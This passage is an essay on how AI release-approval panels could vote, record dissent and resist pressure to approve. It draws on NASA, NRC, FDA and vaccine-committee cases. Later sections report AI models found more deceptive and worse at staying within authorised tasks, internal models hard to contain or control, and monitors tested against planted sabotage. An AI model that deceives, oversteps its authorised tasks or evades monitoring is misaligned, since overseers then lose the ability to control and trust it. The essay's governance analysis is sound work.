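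A developer that wants approvals can control a veto by choosing who holds it. If one person has the veto on biological risk, appointing a lenient biologist may be enough, particularly if the other members stop examining the subject and rely on the biologist. Vetoes also make it easier for someone to stop a release, such as a member with ties to a competitor. Under a simple majority, either side needs five of nine members. If approval takes seven votes, opponents need only three to block it, and under unanimity they need one. If all nine members held a veto and each had an independent 5% chance of blocking a good release for a bad reason, the panel would lose 37% of good releases.

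The opposite danger is that nobody ever uses the veto. A person who blocks a release alone takes the blame for the delay and can rarely prove that the veto prevented anything. If a specialist notices 90% of serious flaws but vetoes in only one in five of those cases, the veto stops 18% of serious flaws. The developer can still tell the public that an expert had the power to say no. A record without vetoes doesn't show whether the models were safe or the specialist was reluctant. The developer could test for reluctance by giving the panel a realistic but invented release that contains a serious flaw.

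A temporary hold would reduce both problems. The specialist could delay the release for two weeks by naming the concern and the test that would resolve it. The hold would then lapse unless at least two other members supported it. On a panel that requires seven of nine votes, three members can already block a release, so the hold would only give the specialist time to persuade two colleagues. It would also be much easier to use than a permanent veto.

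### Fitting the rule to the decision

A simple majority is a reasonable rule for small or easily reversed steps, such as extending staff access to a model that has already worked well in limited use. It treats a false go and a false no-go as equally bad, and it prevents either a cautious or an enthusiastic minority from controlling the result. For the public release of a much more capable model, a false go is far more harmful than a false no-go, so a supermajority such as seven of nine fits better. In both cases, specialists could be allowed to put a hold on a decision over issues in their own areas.

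A supermajority requirement makes delay more likely, and the company could respond by sending fewer decisions to the panel or by classifying a major release as a minor update. The rules should therefore assign that classification to a named body other than the team that wants the release.

Requests for more evidence should need fewer votes than a release, as they do on the EU's panel. Three of nine members would be a sensible number, because a release needs seven votes and can't get them if three members are unsure. Each request should name a test and a date, though, or three opponents could keep asking for more evidence.

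When the ballot offers several degrees of release, each member can mark the widest one they would accept. The panel then adopts the widest release that enough members accept. Suppose again that four of nine members would release a model to the public, two would offer it only to vetted researchers and three would withhold it. Six members accept the limited release, because the four who would release the model publicly also count. The panel therefore approves a limited release if the rule requires a simple majority, and withholds the model if it requires seven votes. The chair can no longer change the result by choosing which option to put to the vote first. The method works only if everyone who would accept a public release would also accept a limited one, so the chair should check that before counting.

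The rule also has to specify whether approval requires seven of the nine appointed members or seven ninths of those who vote. If two members are ill, the first version requires all the others to agree, while the second requires only six of the seven. Counting appointed members is safer because nobody can make approval easier by scheduling the vote for a day when two sceptics are away. The panel could appoint substitutes in advance for members who have to stand aside because of a conflict of interest, so that a recusal neither makes approval easier nor counts as a vote against the release.

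## How disagreement is recorded

When a panel votes seven to two for a release, the release authority still doesn't know why two members disagreed or whether they had the same concern. A dissent record fills this gap by stating in writing who disagreed, why, and how the release authority answered.

A record of each objection and the reason for it helps the person making the decision. If two members object because they distrust the same monitor, another week of testing might satisfy both, while unrelated objections would need separate answers. The record also gives dissenters some protection, because nobody can later claim they stayed silent. And it lets the panel learn from its decisions. If a dissenter writes that attackers will get past the safeguards within a month, the panel can check a month later whether they did.

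### From an objection to a written answer

*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes two kinds of dissent channel. Some only make sure that leaders know about a disagreement, while others require someone to investigate it and reach a conclusion.

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* advises staff to support a decision they disagree with unless they think the issue is important enough for the next level of management to review. If they dissent formally, NASA's rules require the two sides to write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The higher manager must then decide and give the dissenter the decision in writing. The dissenter can appeal again, as far as NASA's administrator. Listing the agreed facts shows whether the two sides disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

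The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two ways to record disagreement. An employee who is asked to sign off on a draft can file a "non-concurrence", which requires a formal written response. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, a senior manager decides, and the filer can appeal to the agency's executive director. According to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), staff can file a differing professional opinion anonymously, but they cannot file a non-concurrence anonymously.

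When their experts disagree, the European Medicines Agency, the IPCC and the FDA mainly report the disagreement. If the European agency's medicines committee can't reach consensus, EU law requires its opinion to include the divergent positions and the grounds for them. The agency publishes these with its assessment of the medicine, so the company and doctors can see why the minority disagreed.

The IPCC records scientific differences in the scientific document where appropriate, and differences over policy or procedure in the report of the meeting. It does this only on request, so a delegation that doesn't ask may leave no record of its objection. Germany's failed attempt to change the 2007 sea-level table became widely known because a member of its delegation wrote about it on a blog.

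FDA committee members explain their votes aloud right after voting, and a public transcript records their explanations. This is quick and makes it hard for anyone to rewrite a member's reasons. But a remark made in a minute or two may leave out the evidence behind it, and the FDA does not have to answer each member.

### The shuttle launch that two officials opposed

In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a 1.67-pound piece of foam had knocked a hole in its wing during launch. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a one-pound piece came off its fuel tank. Before Discovery's next flight, STS-121, NASA removed the foam structures that had shed this piece. It kept 37 smaller ones, called ice-frost ramps, which stop ice from forming on metal brackets. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about a tenth of a pound, but based on models, pieces twice as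 heavy might break away. NASA tested a new ramp design, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, so managers kept the old one.

NASA's engineers rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning that over about 100 flights, foam from a ramp would probably cause catastrophic damage. At the flight readiness review, which ended on 17 June 2006, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese voted "no-go", and every other board member voted "go", according to SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable.

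The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch and explained why at a press conference that day. The shuttle had flown 114 times without a loss caused by the ramps, so Griffin doubted that such a loss was "probable". NASA did not yet have a better ramp design. If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue. NASA also had to finish building the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, which Griffin thought justified some risk to the programme.

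O'Connor and Scolese signed the flight certificate and added handwritten notes saying they were "no-go" but did not object to the launch, as Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*. They thought the ramps threatened the shuttle but not the crew. O'Connor did not appeal, because an appeal would have gone to Griffin, who had attended the review and already accepted the risk. Two days later, NASA published a joint statement in which both men said the ramps should be redesigned before the flight.

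The record showed that the two sides disagreed less than their votes suggested, since both accepted the risk to the crew. Outsiders could also use it to check Griffin's reasons, and the argument from past flights was weak. Suppose "probable" meant a 50% chance of disaster over 100 flights, or about 0.7% per flight. The shuttle would then have had about a 45% chance of flying 114 times without such a disaster, so its flight history was little evidence against the engineers' rating. NASA planned about 17 more flights, and a 0.7% risk on each would add up to about 11%.

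The rescue plan also had a weakness. O'Connor acknowledged that a rescue shuttle would have flown with the same ramps, because NASA would have had no time to change them. He also accepted that the two handwritten statements looked contradictory. An AI panel could avoid this confusion by asking members whether they would approve the release and, as a separate question for those who would not, whether they want someone more senior to review it.

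Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. The safe return gave almost no evidence about who was right about the risk, because the flight would have gone well 99.3% of the time if the chance of disaster was 0.7%, and 99.93% of the time if it was ten times lower. Photographs of the tank were more useful because they showed how much foam the ramps had lost, which Spaceflight Now reported was very little. NASA still rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic" after the flight.

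### Critics of the Artemis II heat shield

Twenty years later, NASA had a similar dispute over Artemis II, and this time it invited outside critics to a meeting. The Orion spacecraft's heat shield had lost chunks of material on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022. NASA concluded that the material was not porous enough to let hot gas escape. It decided to fly a nearly identical shield on Artemis II, with astronauts aboard, but change the re-entry path so that less heat would build up.

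An independent review team unanimously supported NASA's decision to fly the Orion heat shield. Its chair, Paul Hill, later said that two people had at first opposed flying the shield and that the team had argued over its conclusions "sentence by sentence", according to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*. Hill said NASA's testing and its engineers' openness won the team over. Those are good reasons to change one's mind, and they would have been worth recording in detail. But NASA released only a heavily redacted copy of the team's report, which made some critics more suspicious.

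In January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, brought the engineers together with several outside critics for more than three hours. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* recounts that two reporters also attended. NASA then confirmed its plan. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had served on a review team, told reporters that this was a "deviant heat shield" but still supported the flight. Charles Camarda, another former astronaut, attended the meeting and remained opposed. According to Scientific American, he objected that NASA had not first tried the new re-entry path without a crew.

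The meeting let the critics be heard and made their views public. But it came late, since the rocket moved to its launchpad on 17 January and replacing the shield at that point would have meant a long delay. Outside critics also had no vote, so when every team polled "go" in March, the result did not include Camarda's objection. A panel that consults outsiders should attach their objections and its answers to the record of its vote.

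The crew returned safely on 10 April. In October, NASA (2026) reported that the shield had performed as expected. *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the shield had nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Because the two shields were so similar, this is good evidence that the new path reduced the damage. It does not address Camarda's objection that NASA should have found this out before putting people on board.

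### Whether staff use these channels

The best evidence on the use of dissent channels comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its staff make thousands of decisions a year but use the two formal channels about ten times or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff may be settling most disagreements informally, or they may be afraid to file. Harrison concluded that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it does not measure how well the channels work.

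Surveys suggest that fear explains part of the low use. In an internal NRC study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), about 62% of staff in 2015 were willing to use the channels and about 15% were not. Of the unwilling staff, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, which is about 12% of all staff. If members of an AI panel were equally fearful, a panel of nine would have about a 69% chance of including at least one person who would hold back. Panel members may be bolder than ordinary staff because they have been asked for their views, but they may also have more to lose.

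The same study found that 77% of staff thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC in 2015, up from 45% in 1998. Most of the improvement came before 2009, however, and the share who believed that managers actively tried to detect and prevent retaliation fell from 57% in 2012 to 49% in 2015.

People who had used the channels were much more negative. In a 2013 survey of employees who had filed non-concurrences, 75% reported poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Others felt that managers had excluded them from work or passed them over for career opportunities.

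These figures don't show how common retaliation was. Few people had used the channels, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Lochbaum (2018) inferred in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that only about nine people answered the 2013 survey on differing professional opinions, so each counted for 11 percentage points. Some employees would also have received lower ratings whether or not they had filed anything.

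The agency's inspector general checked some of the claims against personnel records in 2010. In several cases, the employee's rating had fallen just after the filing, but the inspector general could not show that the filing was the cause. That is weak evidence of punishment, though it would be enough to discourage a colleague who heard about it. Lochbaum, a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the study proved that staff were afraid to speak. The NRC said the data did not conclusively show this.

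Delay is another reason not to file. Non-concurrences used to take 59 working days, and the agency did not always meet its target of 135 working days for differing professional opinions. In March 2026, it set new targets of 11 to 15 days and 11 to 21 days. Staff who handle a case now work on nothing else until it is finished, and the agency uses a screening tool to direct more effort to issues that matter more for safety. The first two trials took an average of 7.5 days.

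An AI panel, which may have only weeks to decide, would need something close to the new timetable. But screening by importance can go wrong when the dissenter argues that colleagues have underestimated the danger. Someone outside the team that wants the release should do the screening, and the dissenter should be able to challenge the result.

It is harder to say whether these dissent channels improve decisions. POGO found few public cases where dissent had changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration. Successful objections may be less visible, though, because a manager who expects a formal dissent may fix the problem before anyone files one. Senior NRC managers told Harrison they would keep the channels even if no filing ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal answer.

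### What an AI panel should write down

OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't require a minority statement from the Safety Advisory Group, so the company's record could contain only the chair's reasoning. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework through a separate policy, but that doesn't help a member who thinks the group followed the rules and reached the wrong answer.

OpenAI could fix this with a short addition to the framework. Any member who voted against the recommendation would write a one-page explanation, which would go to the chief executive unedited along with the majority's reasons. For example, a member might write, "The monitor missed four of 20 planted attempts at sabotage. I would vote 'go' if it caught at least 58 of 60 new ones." The chief executive could then order that test or explain in writing why it was unnecessary, which would be much harder to do if the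 member had written only "I am uncomfortable with this release."

Members who vote "go" despite serious doubts should be able to add a statement too. Otherwise the record would omit the doubts of everyone who, in NASA's terms, disagreed but supported the decision. These statements should stay optional, because if all nine members had to write one for every release, the statements would soon become nearly identical.

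The chief executive's answer is the part of a dissent's record most likely to be missing. At the FDA's drug centre, a manager who decides against a recommendation in an internal dispute has to write a memo explaining why, and an AI company could copy this rule. The chief executive should say whether they reject the evidence, think the safeguards are sufficient or accept the risk. An answer such as "we considered this concern carefully" should not count. If the chief executive never answers, the board should receive the dissent with a note that it went unanswered.

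### Who should see a dissent

Publishing dissents lets outsiders judge whether the company answered them well, and makes it harder for an executive to ignore a warning. Publication can also make members more cautious. A biologist who expects to see a dissent in the newspapers may soften it, or may vote with the majority to avoid damaging the company. Other members may write for the public instead of for the person deciding.

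Publishing transcripts can discourage disagreement even after a long delay. In 1993, the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but took less part in back-and-forth debate. They judged the overall effect to be positive.

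An AI panel could get much of the benefit by publishing signed statements and keeping the discussion private. Members could then raise half-formed doubts without fear of being quoted. Making dissent visible may even encourage it if colleagues can see that it gets a serious answer. Harrison reports that the FDA's staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible, although other changes could have contributed.

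Confidential documents can leak. The NRC redacted some of the survey results in its study to protect the few people who had filed dissents, but Lochbaum obtained and published an unredacted page. On a panel of nine, leaving out a dissenter's name offers little protection, since colleagues can usually guess who wrote an objection about virology. A company's lawyers may also discourage written objections that could become evidence in a lawsuit. Members would then raise their doubts only aloud, leaving no written record if the chief executive later forgot them.

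| Who sees the dissent, and when | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The public, at release | Outsiders can challenge the decision while the company can still restrict or withdraw the model | Members may censor themselves, and some details could help attackers |
| The public, after a delay | Researchers can compare the warnings with what happened | Publication comes too late to affect the release |
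| A regulator only, before release | Someone outside the company can ask questions without exposing secrets | The public has to trust the regulator to act |

A developer could combine all three. The board and the regulator would receive the full signed dissents before the release. On the day of release, the company would publish the vote and a short account of each objection and its answer, without names. It would publish the dissents themselves a year later, when many of the security details would be out of date. A year is a guess, but the delay should be short enough that the same executives are likely still there to answer questions.

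The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets people who file a differing professional opinion choose whether to make the final case file public. AI panel members could similarly choose whether to be named, but they should not be able to keep the objection itself secret, because the public has an interest in knowing that an expert warned against a release. The company would still need to remove details that could help someone misuse the model. The dissenter should check the edited version and be free to add that the cuts have weakened the argument.

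## Pressure to approve

Voting rules and dissent records protect a decision only if people use them when a "no" would have serious consequences. By the time a release panel meets, the company may have announced a date and promised the model to customers, so members can feel pressure to say "go" even if nobody orders them to. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is one of the best-documented examples of this pressure. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission later questioned nearly everyone who had taken part in the launch decision the evening before.

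### The evening before Challenger

A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of Challenger's two booster rockets against hot gas. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes growing worry about these seals at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed them. In July 1985, after a flight had damaged a backup O-ring, Marshall placed a formal constraint on later launches. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The officials in charge of Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the documents for the shuttle's readiness reviews did not mention the O-ring problems.

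On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). That evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah explained their concerns by telephone to NASA staff at Marshall and at the launch site. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the used boosters, said the cold would harden the rubber O-rings and make them slower to seal the joint. After the 53°F flight, he had found jet-black grease between the O-rings, which meant hot gas had got past the first seal. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F was much worse, but when NASA asked for numbers, he had none to add. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

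Mulloy rejected the reasoning. He cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed quickly enough at 30°F, though neither test used a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Witnesses at the launch site heard Mulloy ask whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later said the remark was taken out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch.

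NASA had some reason to be sceptical. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Thiokol was relying on the same data it had used to support earlier launches.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Jerald Mason, its most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, Boisjoly showed them his photographs again, and both gave up when they saw they were not getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first failed. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour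 of launching and that nobody had polled them.

When the call resumed, a Thiokol manager read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call, but NASA staff told him it was not his concern.

The objection never reached the top of the launch chain.

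| Official | Position | What they had heard before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Managers at Marshall | The whole call, except Thiokol's private discussion |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Some Thiokol staff had opposed a launch below 53°F, but the matter was settled |
| Arnold Aldrich | Head of the shuttle programme | Concerns about ice and the ships that would recover the boosters |
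| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Jesse Moore | NASA associate administrator, head of the launch chain | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Mulloy called Aldrich shortly after the teleconference but did not mention the O-rings. His reasons were that no launch rule was involved and that his level of management had resolved the issue. Thomas testified that NASA would not have launched if he himself had known. That is easy to say after an accident, but the Rogers Commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have launched.

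### How the engineers came to have to prove danger

The burden of proof changed that evening without anyone saying so. Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its claim to be ready to fly, and Lund was used to that. This time NASA kept asking for more evidence of danger, and Thiokol's managers tried to supply it. Lund told the commission that he realised only days later that "the roles kind of switched". When he could not prove that the booster would fail, he supported the launch.

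Such proof was never available. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that a prediction that every joint would fail would have been wrong, because only one of Challenger's six joints failed.

The engineers could have made a much better case from data they already had. They and NASA had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, and those showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The Rogers Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is C(20, 3)/C(24, 7), or about 0.3%. With this comparison, the engineers could have answered the objection about the 75°F flight, though they could not have proved that a joint would fail at 26°F.

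The people involved disagreed about how much NASA's reaction mattered. Mason said it made little difference to him. Lund said he had never heard such comments from Marshall before, and Boisjoly thought his managers were under a lot of pressure. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer.

### Normalisation of deviance

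In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. When she began studying the accident, she had expected to find that they knowingly broke the rules to protect the schedule.

Thiokol designed the joints in the space shuttle's boosters so that hot gas would not damage the O-rings. When a 1981 flight returned with a damaged O-ring, engineers investigated, calculated that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted the damage. After that, they accepted new damage if it fell within the range they had already accepted or if they could explain it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision seemed reasonable to the people who made it and was properly documented, but over several years they came to accept damage that the original design did not allow.

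Vaughan's account conflicts with part of the Rogers Commission's. The commission criticised Marshall's managers for waiving constraints at the expense of safety and for keeping problems to themselves. Vaughan saw the waivers as a formal procedure that the managers used as NASA intended. She argued that the final teleconference also followed normal practice, because engineers at both organisations expected numbers and Boisjoly's photographs did not meet a standard that he and his colleagues normally applied to others.

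The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If managers knowingly broke the rules, NASA could replace them and enforce the rules better. If Vaughan is right, new managers who follow the same rules will probably repeat the mistake. Her account fits the years before the launch very well. I find it less convincing for the private discussion, in which a vice-president of engineering changed his recommendation after his superior asked him to stop thinking as an engineer.

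A release panel's standard can drift if the panel compares each model only with the previous one. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of planted sabotage attempts by a developer's first model, and the panel accepts each later model if the miss rate is at most 1.2 times the rate for the previous model. The miss rate could reach 5% after five more releases and 12% after ten, although no single increase looked alarming. The panel should therefore compare each model with the standard it set at the start. If the panel wants to relax that standard, it should vote on the change separately, before seeing the next model's results.

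### Columbia and Starliner

Foam from the fuel tank had been hitting shuttles for years before it fatally damaged Columbia's wing in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated these strikes without enough engineering justification, while the programme's safety staff stayed silent. Schedule pressure had also returned, according to the board's findings in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. NASA was trying to finish a major stage of the space station by February 2004.

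The burden of proof had also moved again. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the wing to see whether the foam had damaged it. Managers would not request them unless the engineers first showed that there was a danger, but the engineers needed the photographs to show that.

NASA changed some procedures after Challenger. It argued that even lower-level employees could now raise concerns in preflight reviews and halt a launch, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* (2003). But a right to speak at a review does little about a problem that everyone has stopped seeing as serious, and it did not cover decisions made during the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed both accidents on NASA's organisational system as well as the hardware. The same pattern returned 17 years later under different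 managers, which supports Vaughan's argument.

The crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner shows a different source of pressure. In June 2024, Starliner took two astronauts to the International Space Station for a mission NASA had expected to last eight to 14 days. Its propulsion system malfunctioned, and it lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station. Starliner stayed there until September and returned without the astronauts, who came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

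In February 2026, NASA published an independent team's investigation of the Starliner flight, which found hardware failures, gaps in how NASA and Boeing had qualified the craft, poor leadership and a breakdown in culture. When it announced the findings, NASA admitted that it had let its wish for two companies that could carry astronauts influence its engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that the failures of decision-making and leadership were more troubling than the hardware failures. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) says the agency put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, which also includes Challenger and Columbia.

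Isaacman took over long after the flight, so admitting these mistakes was easier for him than it would have been for his predecessor. But the investigators had finished their work before he arrived.

Having two companies that can fly crews is a sensible safety goal, because one can fly if the other's craft has a fault. An AI company can face the same kind of pressure from a goal it sincerely believes in, such as giving defenders a cyber tool before attackers have one. Panel members may find this harder to resist than a demand for profit. But even strong pressure does not always prevail. NASA refused to bring the crew back on Starliner, although the decision embarrassed Boeing and weakened the case for a second provider.

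### Replacing the panel

Someone who expects unwelcome advice can replace the advisers. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Kennedy said that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and approved vaccines too readily, and that only a complete change would restore public trust. He also objected that the previous administration had appointed every member, so the new one could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

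Conflicts of interest are a fair concern, but dismissing everyone also removed members who had no conflict and let one person choose an entirely new committee. Newsday reported that supporters of "medical freedom" welcomed the dismissals, while paediatricians were horrified. According to Truthout, the American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued, accusing Kennedy of "packing" the committee to get the opinions he wanted.

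On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour. US law requires such committees to be balanced, and Murphy found that this one probably was not. He reviewed the new members one by one and suspended 13 of 15 appointments, along with votes from three meetings. According to YubaNet, he concluded that the appointment process had "tainted" the full committee. Murphy also blocked a CDC decision to recommend fewer routine childhood vaccines.

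The government accepted most of the ruling for now but appealed against the suspension of the members. In the lower court, it had argued that any suspension should cover only as many appointments as needed to restore balance, according to *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed this remedy, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). By then, the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

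The law therefore let outsiders challenge the new membership, but a ruling took nine months, after which the country had no working committee. The pressure in this case also favoured stricter advice on vaccines, since a leader can pack a panel to get a "no" as easily as a "yes".

The balance requirement applies to committees that advise the federal government, not to a private company's internal panel. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so the company's leadership could replace the whole group within a year by not renewing them. If nine members served staggered three-year terms, with three seats opening each year, leadership would need two rounds of appointments to choose a majority. The board could also require a stated reason for any early removal.

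### Pressure at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to go public, which gives them a reason to show investors a steady flow of new models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about the dangers of AI. Another investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible.

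Staff can push against approval. When OpenAI paused some model work in August, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom said more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company had already lost its head of safety systems and other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics. A company that cannot easily replace such people has a commercial reason to listen to them.

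The dispute about OpenAI's preparedness team is partly about what counts as disbanding it. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI divided the team's work among existing teams, a change the company described as streamlining before its share sale. OpenAI replied that the team remains and that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, as Constantin notes, senior staff in different teams now handle different risks.

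This arrangement might work well, because specialists who sit with the researchers can learn about a problem earlier. According to The Next Web, OpenAI argued that merging safety with research would give safety staff a more direct role in launch decisions. But someone still has to consider the risks together, because a model that is slightly worse in cybersecurity, deception and containment could be much more dangerous than it appears in any one report. OpenAI had also closed three earlier safety teams since May 2024. Jan Leike, who led one of them, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

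In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni argue that their abrupt dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three deny leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Both say they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time, although the company was still writing some of its rules. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access, and that she reported it within minutes.

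The letter gives one side of a personnel dispute. OpenAI may have had good reasons to protect confidential material, and the letter does not include the company's full grounds, so readers cannot judge from it whether the dismissals were fair. But even justified dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking up. If staff don't know whether they could be fired for talking to an outside evaluator, many will keep quiet.

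Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict outside assessors' access. OpenAI included METR among its four embedded assessors in November, so it had not ended that work. But in December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which suggests that the concern about access was reasonable.

OpenAI can also stick to a decision not to release a model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

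This is good evidence that safety staff could still affect a release after the reorganisation, but weaker evidence that they could stop one the company badly needed. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI could drop one update without leaving customers with an old product, and it had a replacement about two months later. The reports also don't make clear whether the Safety Advisory Group voted, or whether leadership, which can decide without the group, simply agreed with the testers.

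Later models may test this more severely. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

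"Many" employees could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. Before voting on a model's release, a panel could find out by anonymously surveying everyone who had worked on it. If 60% of them opposed release while every formal report supported it, the panel would have a strong reason to ask what the reports had left out. The survey should also cover internal deployment, because employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe.

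### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**A separate budget and reporting line** has the best record, though nobody has tested it in a controlled study. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended an engineering authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The US Navy already had a similar arrangement for submarines under SUBSAFE, a programme it created after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE gave authority over safety-critical parts to engineers outside the project manager's control. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 but only one since, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

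The Navy also improved its designs and inspections over this period, so the results cannot be credited to separate authority alone. At NASA, the two objections to shuttle flight STS-121 did reach the administrator through the separate line, although he launched anyway. An AI company could let safety specialists work alongside researchers but have the board's safety committee decide the specialists' budget, pay and promotions.

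**A fixed review time** can help if it is a minimum and harm if it is a maximum. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied the FDA's deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Difficult cases may take until the deadline anyway, so the deadlines may not have caused all of these problems. Still, the finding is a reason to avoid giving a panel a deadline for its decision.

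A minimum review period is safer. For example, a panel could have at least ten working days after receiving the complete evidence, and the count could restart if the developer substantially changes the model. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule directly, but the Challenger launch decision suggests that it might help. Thiokol's engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and one more day might have been enough for someone to add the flights without O-ring damage.

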